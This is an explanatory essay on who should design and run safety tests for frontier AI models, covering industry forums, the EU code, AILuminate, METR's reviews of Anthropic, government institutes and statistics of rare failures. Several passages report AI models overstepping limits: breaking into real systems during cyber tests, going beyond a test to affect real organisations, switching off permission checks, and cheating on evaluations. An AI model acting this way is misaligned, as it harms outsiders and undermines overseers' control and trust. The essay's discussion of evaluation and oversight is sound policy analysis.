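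The code's chapter on safety and security goes further than either American effort. Developers that sign it agree to test their models with up-to-date methods, make a serious attempt at elicitation and bring in independent evaluators. They can go without these evaluators if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Like the EMPAIA committee's paper, the code sets rules for method without supplying a common test set.

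Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. A company that follows the code can use it to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A year later, Meta's chief executive was drafting the Joint Commitment, which is not backed by law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

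### AILuminate

A group that includes both developers and outsiders can also produce a working test. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. Its working group included staff from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, academics from Stanford, Columbia and other universities, and civil society representatives. Ghosh, Frase, Williams and colleagues describe the method in *AILuminate* (2025).

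The benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a single message. It covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, hate speech, privacy and weapons capable of mass casualties. The group had to agree on what counts as harmful, much as pathologists must agree on what counts as a stained cell. It wrote an assessment standard that describes which answers break the rules for each hazard. Software applies the standard because people could not read so many answers for every chatbot.

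MLCommons has about 12,000 prompts for practice and another 12,000 that it keeps hidden for the official test. A developer can improve its model with the first set, but cannot simply train it to refuse the questions in the second. EMPAIA's validation service hides its slides from vendors for the same reason.

Each chatbot receives one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". To earn "Excellent", a chatbot may break the rules in no more than 0.1% of its answers, or about 12 in 12,000. The other grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference built from openly available models. In the first round, no chatbot received "Excellent". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet received "Very Good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o received "Good".

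Unlike the other efforts, AILuminate combines a common test set with a common protocol and a single tester. It could do so partly because its task is narrow. A model that refuses a request for a weapon scores well, however much it knows about weapons. The dangerous abilities that most worry the Forum's members are harder to test, since testers must get past the refusals, give the model tools and let it work for hours.

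### Who takes part and who pays

| Effort | Who takes part | Who pays | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPAIA | Pathologists, researchers and vendors | The public during the project; later also members and customers | An interface, advice on test data and a pilot validation service |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers, with invited experts | Mainly industry | Reports, an agreement to share information and grants for outside tests |
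| Joint Commitment | Six companies and the White House | Each company hires its own auditor | Pledges on controls, audits and board oversight |
| EU Code of Practice | 13 independent experts, advised by more than 1,000 participants | The European Commission runs the process | Rules for method that help companies show they obey the law |
| AILuminate | Companies, academics and civil society | A consortium with industry members | A test set, a protocol and published grades |

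EMPAIA included pathologists, who would use the software and had a professional reason to want it tested properly. The frontier forums have no close equivalent. A hospital that buys a poor program has to deal with its mistakes, and many companies that buy access to a frontier model have a similar interest in whether it writes good code or invents facts. They have much less interest in whether it could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the victims would probably be other people. Customers therefore cannot fully represent the public in a forum on catastrophic risks, which is a reason to include civil society groups and independent scientists even if they know less about running the models.

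### Would companies write tests they can pass?

The obvious objection to all these forums is that developers have an interest in easy tests. They could leave out subjects in which their models look dangerous, set a threshold just above their current scores or make little effort to elicit their models' full capabilities. They may also have relevant expertise but fail to act on it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the breach.

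One reply is that rivals check each other's proposals. If Anthropic proposed a test that happened to suit Claude, OpenAI and Google would notice. This scrutiny should protect against favouritism, and it probably helped the drug companies accept Blueprint. But it offers no protection when every company would benefit from the same weak test.

Another reply is to limit the power of any one group. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about climate and energy standards, sets out ten rules for this purpose. Under these rules, standards bodies should publish their sources of funding, prevent any single interest from dominating, and show how they dealt with each comment. Industry should have no say in choosing the people who represent everyone else. A board made up only of developers would therefore be a poor place to settle a binding test, although the Forum does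 not present itself as a regulator. The EU's code would do better on who drafted it than on equal access.

Developers could also help write a test without running it. They might advise on tools, costs and elicitation, while someone else chose the hidden questions, ran the models and published the scores. AILuminate and EMPAIA's validation service both work roughly like this. The Forum describes a weaker separation, in which most developers keep their testing teams apart from the teams that build the models. Separate testers may catch mistakes the builders overlook, but both teams answer to the same management.

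Supporters can also point to evidence that companies can help write demanding tests. The EMPAIA committee, which included vendors' staff, asked for more varied slides than most published tests of commercial products have used. AILuminate's working group set a standard for "Excellent" that no chatbot met in the first round. However, a bad result did not stop anyone from selling a product in either case, and a company willing to accept a "Good" from MLCommons may argue much harder over a test that could delay its next model.

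## The case for tests set outside the companies

Critics of a developers' forum want outsiders with no stake in the results to choose the tests as well as run them. The EMPAIA committee's position only partly matches this. It preferred that an independent body run the final test, but vendors' staff helped write the advice on how to build that test.

At a Stanford workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, this can bias the results and make them hard to apply beyond one setting.

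In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026), a researcher who had just joined the evaluation group METR, argues that every frontier company underinvests in safety because competition makes falling behind too damaging. The case for outside tests therefore does not depend on companies acting in bad faith.

Companies also make mistakes. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters did not run on 133 million chats with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, but anyone who had relied on the company's description of its safeguards would have been wrong about those chats for eleven months.

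### What private evaluators offer

A private evaluator can specialise in one kind of risk and work with several rival developers without competing against any of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside a company might escape its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. The pilot is one of the clearest cases so far of competing developers letting the same outsider examine the same risk at the same time.

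Evaluators can also check a developer's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because the conclusion was supported by its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

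Preparing for an outside review can uncover a problem before the review begins. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An AI agent had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

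The same episode is also a reason for caution about outside testers. One evaluation partner built all the tests in which the four incidents occurred. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

### Three levels of access

The conclusions an evaluator can draw depend on what the developer lets it see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into use of the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three levels, each including everything in the previous one.

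| Level | Use of the model | Information | Business days | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read the answers and written reasoning; try training snapshots and versions without safety training; switch filters off | Outline of the training data, system prompt, safeguards, statements about the company's own test results | At least 20 | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses |
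| AL2 (grey-box) | Train the model further on chosen data, change how it selects words, see the probabilities of its outputs and the filters' responses | Deployment settings, detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 | More reliably, what the model can do and how well its safeguards withstand attack |
| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings; examine the filters directly | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 | Most accurately, what the model can do, including abilities it may hide, and whether the company's reported results hold up |

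At AL1, a dangerous answer is good evidence of danger, but a harmless one may only mean that the testers missed the right prompt. At AL2, testers can also train the model further, which gives a firmer upper limit on how dangerous it could be because training can bring out knowledge that prompts miss.

Testers who can see a model's probabilities also need far fewer tests. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question about a virus correctly 30% of the time. Testers who ask it 100 times will have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If they can see the probability the model gives to each option, they can read the 30% directly. The difference is greater for rare behaviour, because testers who can't see the probabilities must ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that a model gives once in 10,000 tries. Probabilities are less useful when the model reasons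 at length or works for hours, because the result then depends on many earlier steps.

One kind of access cannot fully replace another. A hidden trigger phrase that changes a model's behaviour may be very hard to find by prompting, even for testers who have the whole training dataset. Extra documents are of little use if testers have no time to read them.

Testers of pathology software rarely need that much access. With enough varied slides, they can estimate the sensitivity of a program such as Paige Prostate using something like AL1 access. This part of clinical validation does not carry over well to frontier models. An independent body with an excellent hidden test set could still miss a model's dangerous abilities if the developer allowed it only to send prompts.

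Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models with significant new capabilities. They think developers could offer AL2 now. AL3 is more experimental, and in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the private evaluator Apollo Research had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 were an improvement, but still only half the code's period.

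### Evaluators' own standards

Evaluators have begun to agree on the conditions they need. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the property in question. Charnock and colleagues report that it recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, information about training, the developer's earlier test results and known weaknesses, where relevant. The forum also recommends that evaluators be able to train a model further if customers can. With a shared standard, evaluators don't have to negotiate these points again with every company.

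*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that the former OpenAI staff who founded the institute AVERI worked with colleagues at 27 other institutions on eight principles for auditing AI. These include independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring. The article also notes that auditors can usually access a model only through its public interface, and that developers' different views of risk make audits hard to compare.

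Like the EMPAIA committee's recommendations, these standards explain how to test but do not supply test cases, so they do not by themselves make two evaluators' scores comparable.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's recent work with Anthropic shows that access makes a difference. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering its models up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting on goals its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The estimate rests on several claims: the models probably lack strong abilities they could use undetected, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. Anthropic acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

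In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

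METR therefore accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. The reasoning matters for the next model because a developer can carry good safeguards over to a more capable system, but if it relies on the model's limited abilities, it loses some of its protection with every improvement.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but could not check the underlying records. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It removed nothing, and the minor changes Jurkovic and colleagues made after receiving its comments did not affect their conclusions.

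METR had better terms by the time the review appeared. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic has no veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

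METR had more extensive access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw a private version of the *Risk Report* and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

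Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's broader findings on research speed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and reveal that the redactions existed. The public had an uncensored review in October, but its reviewers had seen little. The reviewers in November had seen much more, so their heavily redacted review is probably the better guide to what was happening inside the company, though readers have to trust METR's judgement.

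### What public institutes offer

A government institute does not need income from the companies it tests, and it can use secret information. In 2024, AISI cited state-backed evaluators' access to knowledge of national security threats as a reason for state testing. For example, an intelligence agency may know which step in building a weapon is holding back a hostile group but may be unwilling to tell a private evaluator.

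Governments can also act on the results. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's findings inform policy and its daily contact with companies, security agencies and foreign partners. The government hopes the findings will also help companies decide whether and how to release a model.

A public institute can compare models from companies that would never join the same forum. In 2026 AISI tested the cyberattack skills of leading models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. These two performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. This comparison helps a government estimate how soon a dangerous ability will spread, and it would be less convincing if one of the models' developers had made it.

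Testing in Britain and the United States nevertheless depends largely on companies' cooperation. On 12 October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the challenges facing developers, the practices they need most urgently, and how the institute will work with industry and others to develop those practices. AISI says the plan is not a mandate. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes it as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models. Even a public institute seems to want developers' help in working out good practice, although it does not have to let them make the final decision.

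The American framework is narrower. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that called for tests of whether advanced models could carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials finished the framework by its August deadline. The framework lets the government invite companies to take part but not compel them, and the tests do not cover biology or misalignment.

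The benchmark and its threshold are classified. If a model crosses the threshold, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider with the right expertise could catch an error, which is also an argument against developers evaluating their own models. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, while leaving the final decision to the agencies.

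### When governments test together

National institutes have tested several models jointly. Britain and the United States agreed to do so in April 2024 and tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year. In July 2026 they published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyberattack skills. A larger international exercise in 2025 tested AI agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

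Such work has exposed practical details that a common protocol must settle, including the computing budget. Testers usually limit how much text an agent may process before they stop it. AISI found that higher limits changed the measured ability of models, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. If a model needs three million tokens (small pieces of text) to complete an attack, an institute that stops it at one million will record a failure, while one that allows five million may record a success on the same task.

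AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A tester who counts only correct answers may credit a model with a skill it never used, so someone has to examine how the model reached its answers. Two institutes that treat suspected cheating differently will report different scores.

The institutes now discuss these questions in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026. According to AISI, the Canadian institute argued for that meeting that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous data and ways around safeguards. The French institute recommended that, when time and staff are short, evaluators choose what to test by starting with the decision the result will inform.

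### California's "trust but verify" law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but the law does not require them to use any.

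*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves it to companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and the evidence can guide later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

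Under this approach, officials do not have to rewrite the law whenever a test becomes outdated, as they would with a fixed national exam. But, as with the Joint Commitment's audits, two developers could satisfy SB 53 with different tests and thresholds.

Verification also requires people capable of doing it. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough detail about serious incidents. The report discloses that several contributors now work elsewhere in the field, including one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

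### Secrets, staff and dependence

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An outsider could leak a way around the safeguards, misuse an unrestricted model or carry knowledge from one company to another. Even the probabilities available at AL2 can reveal something about a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can keep the model on their own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts and record their activity. Other industries already protect secrets during inspections with confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. These measures can reduce the risk of a leak, but they don't let readers see the evidence behind a redacted conclusion.

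Testing by a public body can also be unsafe. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published the incident, stopped enabling internet access as standard and tightened its security. A pathology program that fails a test gives a wrong answer on an old slide, but a frontier model can affect people outside the test. Outside evaluators of frontier models therefore need secure facilities as well as good questions, which makes it harder to set up many such evaluators.

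Staff are already scarce. Gyges (2026) notes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. A team that small cannot watch everything a developer does, but it can still be useful on a narrow question, as SecureBio was when it found the flaw in GPT-6.2 Astra within days. For broader supervision, the Federation of American Scientists proposes research centres that already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, which it says would keep the extra cost manageable.

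Someone must also pay private evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum's founders providing the first share. This should make evaluators less afraid of losing any one client, and it would improve on the Joint Commitment, under which each company hires its own auditor. But if the companies controlled the fund, evaluators might still hesitate to offend them as a group, so someone else would need to choose who receives the grants.

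The dependence goes beyond money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Its staff also have friends at the companies, and some company employees work in the same building. METR disclosed these social ties itself. Gyges considers them disqualifying and rejects Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors, who work for the government and whom a bank cannot dismiss. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that it can resist pressure, but we cannot tell from it what METR might have written if it had no access to lose.

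Developers tend to describe outside testing as optional. The Frontier Model Forum says that third-party assessments can confirm a company's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise, "where appropriate", which still leaves the company to decide when an outsider is needed. A legal right of access would address this problem better than another promise of independence, because an evaluator could publish an unwelcome result without risking its next assignment.

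Governments have interests of their own. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release. In October 2026 it dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Even an institute with excellent staff and no commercial ties can lose access because of another government's decision. A government might also be tempted to go easy on a national champion or exaggerate a foreign rival's weaknesses. Joint tests offer some protection, since each institute can check the other's work, but Britain and the United States may share an interest in the result when the model is Chinese. Including institutes from more countries would make such a bias easier to detect, if developers and their governments let them all test the same version.

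## Whether a general-purpose model can be tested against a defined use

Developers, private evaluators or governments could write common tests for frontier models, but some researchers doubt that anyone yet knows how to write good ones. If they are right, it is too early to agree on a protocol, regardless of who writes it.

### The case for waiting

*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists what a science of testing needs: a theory of what it measures, instruments that give consistent readings, results that hold outside the test, and repeated refinement. AI testing has little of this so far. The paper reports that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. Apollo Research has compared AI tests unfavourably with shoe tests, in which manufacturers bend the shoe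 repeatedly to see how the material wears.

Many benchmarks are also weak even for their stated purpose. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences and examined construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the review, also titled *Measuring what matters*, only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, so some apparent wins could be due to chance. About half tested something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition.

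In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should debate what concepts such as harmlessness mean, as well as how to measure them. One company might count every refusal as harmless, while another might count a refusal to help a sick person as harmful. If both reported a harmlessness score, readers could not tell from the scores alone that the companies had measured different things.

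A fixed standard could preserve a poor test. Weidinger and colleagues describe how road safety efforts first focused on drivers, through education, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, and attention moved to seat belts and car design. Later, Europe began to consider the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. A binding standard from the first period would have tested drivers and ignored the car. Once companies have built their procedures around a test and regulators have cited it, everyone must agree again to replace it. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

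This is a good argument for putting an expiry date on a protocol, but a weaker one for having no protocol at all. Weidinger and colleagues themselves want shared tools and institutions, because measurements improve with use. People learned to build reliable thermometers partly by noticing that different thermometers gave different readings. The EMPAIA committee also published its advice without knowing how to prove that a test set was representative enough.

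A more serious objection is that the clinical method may not fit general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of single-task software have an obvious target, can cover the situations in which people will use the software, and can be reproduced by other testers. Tests of general-purpose models, it argues, have none of these advantages. More research would not help much if there were no defined use to test against.

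### An intended use without limits

Testers of Paige Prostate know it will receive scans of prostate biopsies with one standard stain, but a frontier model may receive almost anything. Wang and colleagues mention children's stories, legal documents, computer code and decisions about job applicants, each with its own risks and body of law.

Without a target population, the usual statistics lose much of their meaning. If a model scores 61% on the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points. That margin estimates how much the score might change if the same experts wrote another 322 questions of the same kind. It does not measure how often the model would be right when a student, a virologist or a would-be attacker asked for help, because the questions are not a sample of those requests.

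Developers have records of how people have used earlier models, and Weidinger and colleagues see promise in building tests from them. Such tests would work well for common tasks such as fixing code, but badly for dangerous tasks, which are rare in the records and which people may disguise. The records also don't cover uses that only a new model makes possible.

The FDA raised the same difficulty in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports the agency's concern that these products may have too many different inputs and outputs for testing on a representative sample to be practical. The EMPAIA committee's advice centers on such sampling. It would be even harder to do for a model that also writes software than for a medical chatbot.

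Reproducibility is the easiest of the three properties to restore. A model may give different answers to the same question, but testers can ask it many times and report how much the answers vary. A protocol can also specify the model version, tools and settings.

### A stand-in for the reference standard

Many questions have known answers, and testers can score a model on them much as they would score pathology software on a slide. For the most serious dangers, the reference standard would have to be the harm itself, such as whether a person could make a working weapon with the model's help. Nobody can responsibly run that test, so testers use a safer task and assume that success at it predicts success at the dangerous one.

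Pathology researchers make a similar assumption when they measure how well doctors read slides and hope that patients benefit, but they can check it by following patients. With weapons, researchers can check the assumption only partly, by comparing an easy substitute with a more realistic one.

Two papers from February 2026 show why that matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices attempted biology tasks on a computer, some with AI models and some with ordinary internet access. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. The models gave no clear benefit on one benchmark of long virology questions.

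In the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices did practical work in a laboratory. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the gap between their results could have more than one cause. Still, a developer who had seen only the first study would probably have expected the models to help much more in the laboratory than the second study found.

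### Rare failures and people who look for them

The EMPAIA committee wanted test sets to contain easy and difficult slides in the proportions that laboratories see. The average score then predicts how the program will do in practice, because nobody prepares biopsies to make the software fail. But people who want to misuse a general-purpose model choose what they type, and they keep the wording that works. A safeguard may stop 99.9% of typical dangerous requests and still fail to stop someone who has found wording that gets past it.

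Even without such people, it takes a great many tests to rule out a rare failure. If a safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million such trials. The last column of the table assumes that the true rate is as high as the limit.

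| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | More than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.999^1,000, the chance that a safeguard which works 999 times out of 1,000 will fail at least once in 1,000 attempts, whether one person makes them all or 1,000 people make one each.

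Real trials are rarely independent. In a test of 3,000 rewordings of 50 questions, the later rewordings add little information, as do the later images in EMPAIA's set of 1,000 from 22 cases. Attackers' attempts are not independent either, because people learn from refusals and share what they learn. But a developer can reduce the number of attempts by closing accounts after a few suspicious requests.

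Failures also differ in how many people they can harm. In the independent test, Paige Prostate missed about one cancer slide in 43. A hospital can reasonably use such a program because each mistake affects one patient and a pathologist also looks at the slide. One successful attempt to misuse a frontier model could harm thousands of people, so even a far lower failure rate may be too high.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises developers to test against both ordinary use and deliberate attack. For attacks, testers can record how long a skilled team needs to get past the safeguards, since a percentage is often the wrong measure. A common protocol could set the team's experience, working hours and access to the model, so that 40 hours for one company's model meant roughly the same as 40 hours for another's. If the team fails, the result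 shows only that this team did not get past the safeguards in the time it had.

### When nobody checks the output

The EMPAIA committee would accept less demanding tests for software that a pathologist can disregard, such as Paige Prostate. The FDA's discussion paper similarly ranks software by its autonomy, from software that only informs to software that acts on its own, and combines this ranking with the severity of a mistake.

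Frontier models increasingly work as agents, which take many steps before anyone looks at the result. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Agents do notice some of their mistakes, so real figures may be better, but accuracy on single questions is a poor guide to performance on long tasks. Rare failures also add up when a model is used many times. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 got around safety controls or switched off permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of cases, which could still mean almost 100 times in a million.

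Human checking is also less protective than the separate error rates would suggest. Paige Prostate alone missed 2.3% of cancer slides, and pathologists working alone missed 10.5%. If their mistakes were unrelated and pathologists accepted every correct alert, pathologists using the software would miss only about 0.24%. They actually missed 3.2%. The two tests used different slides, which may explain some of the difference, but slides that are difficult for software are often difficult for people too, and people sometimes overrule a correct alert.

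Testers should therefore examine the whole system, including any person who must approve an agent's actions. The Forum's brief recommends testing whole systems as well as models, because developers add safeguards around a model before releasing it.

### Testing one use at a time

A model without a single intended use can still have many particular uses, and testers can define and examine these separately. This is the best reply to Wang and colleagues, and they partly give it themselves. They think laws should generally address what people do with AI and the consequences, rather than technical properties of the model such as its size.

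The FDA is considering this for medicine. Under its proposal, the manufacturer of a medical product would test the finished product and could not rely on tests of the underlying model. A company that used a frontier model to build a tool for summarising pathology reports would again have an intended use to test against, and could collect a sample of reports for the test.

Even such a tool may meet too many situations to sample, so the FDA suggests borrowing from the way doctors qualify. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes an exam covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and coping with new circumstances. The product would then undergo some real-world testing, perhaps alongside normal care in a hospital. The standard might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of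 a median clinician. The analogy has a weakness because an AI model may fail in places where no doctor would, so an examiner cannot assume, as with a person, that a model that handles hard cases will also handle easy ones.

Developers don't sell models for making weapons, so a misuse test can't be based on a model's intended use. The Frontier Model Forum instead recommends using threat scenarios, which experts develop from past events and the capabilities they expect models to have. A scenario can specify who the attacker is, how much they know, what equipment is available and which step is hardest. Testers can then recruit participants who match the attacker, such as people with little laboratory experience.

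Testing a model in specific scenarios provides evidence only about those scenarios. A model that passes tests for ten scenarios may fail in an eleventh that nobody thought of, just as a program may do badly on a type of X-ray that experts did not make a separate subset.

Some scenarios are much easier to test than others. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that finding and exploiting a software vulnerability is a relatively objective task, because the attack either works or does not. Testers must still agree on computing budgets and how to treat cheating, but these are ordinary things for a protocol to specify. The claim that the whole field is too immature for common tests is therefore too sweeping. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* makes the related point that people use many kinds of evaluation for many purposes.

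### An example: do models help novices in a laboratory?

The study by Hong and colleagues is a good basis for a protocol because it turns a vague worry about misuse into a testable question, whether access to AI models helps people with little experience complete laboratory tasks. The researchers chose harmless tasks that require some of the skills someone misusing a model would need. The table shows what developers would have to agree on if each ran such a study.

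| Part of the protocol | Choice in the study | Why it needs to be common |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 adults with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques | More experienced people may gain more from a model, or less |
| Comparison | Random assignment to the internet alone or the internet plus AI models | Some people succeed without AI |
| Models | Current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off | Filters could hide what a model can do |
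| Preparation | Four hours of training in using AI, for both groups | Unskilled users may not bring out a model's abilities |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks | A longer trial gives slower learners a chance to finish |
| Main result | Completion of three core tasks | Companies could otherwise pick the most reassuring measure |
| Scoring | Staff who do not know which group a sample came from | Expectations can influence judgement |

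The researchers registered the trial in advance and completed their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. They changed some rules along the way, such as lowering the standard for success on one task after the trial because they had been able to provide so little material. They still did not know which group had done better, so they could not have used the change to favour either. This partly answers the Forum's worry that testers who fix their methods in advance cannot correct flaws they discover later.

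Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times, so the result is not very reassuring.

Other measures were slightly more favourable to the models. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also combined the tasks in one analysis and estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4 times (range 0.74 to 2.62), but they devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

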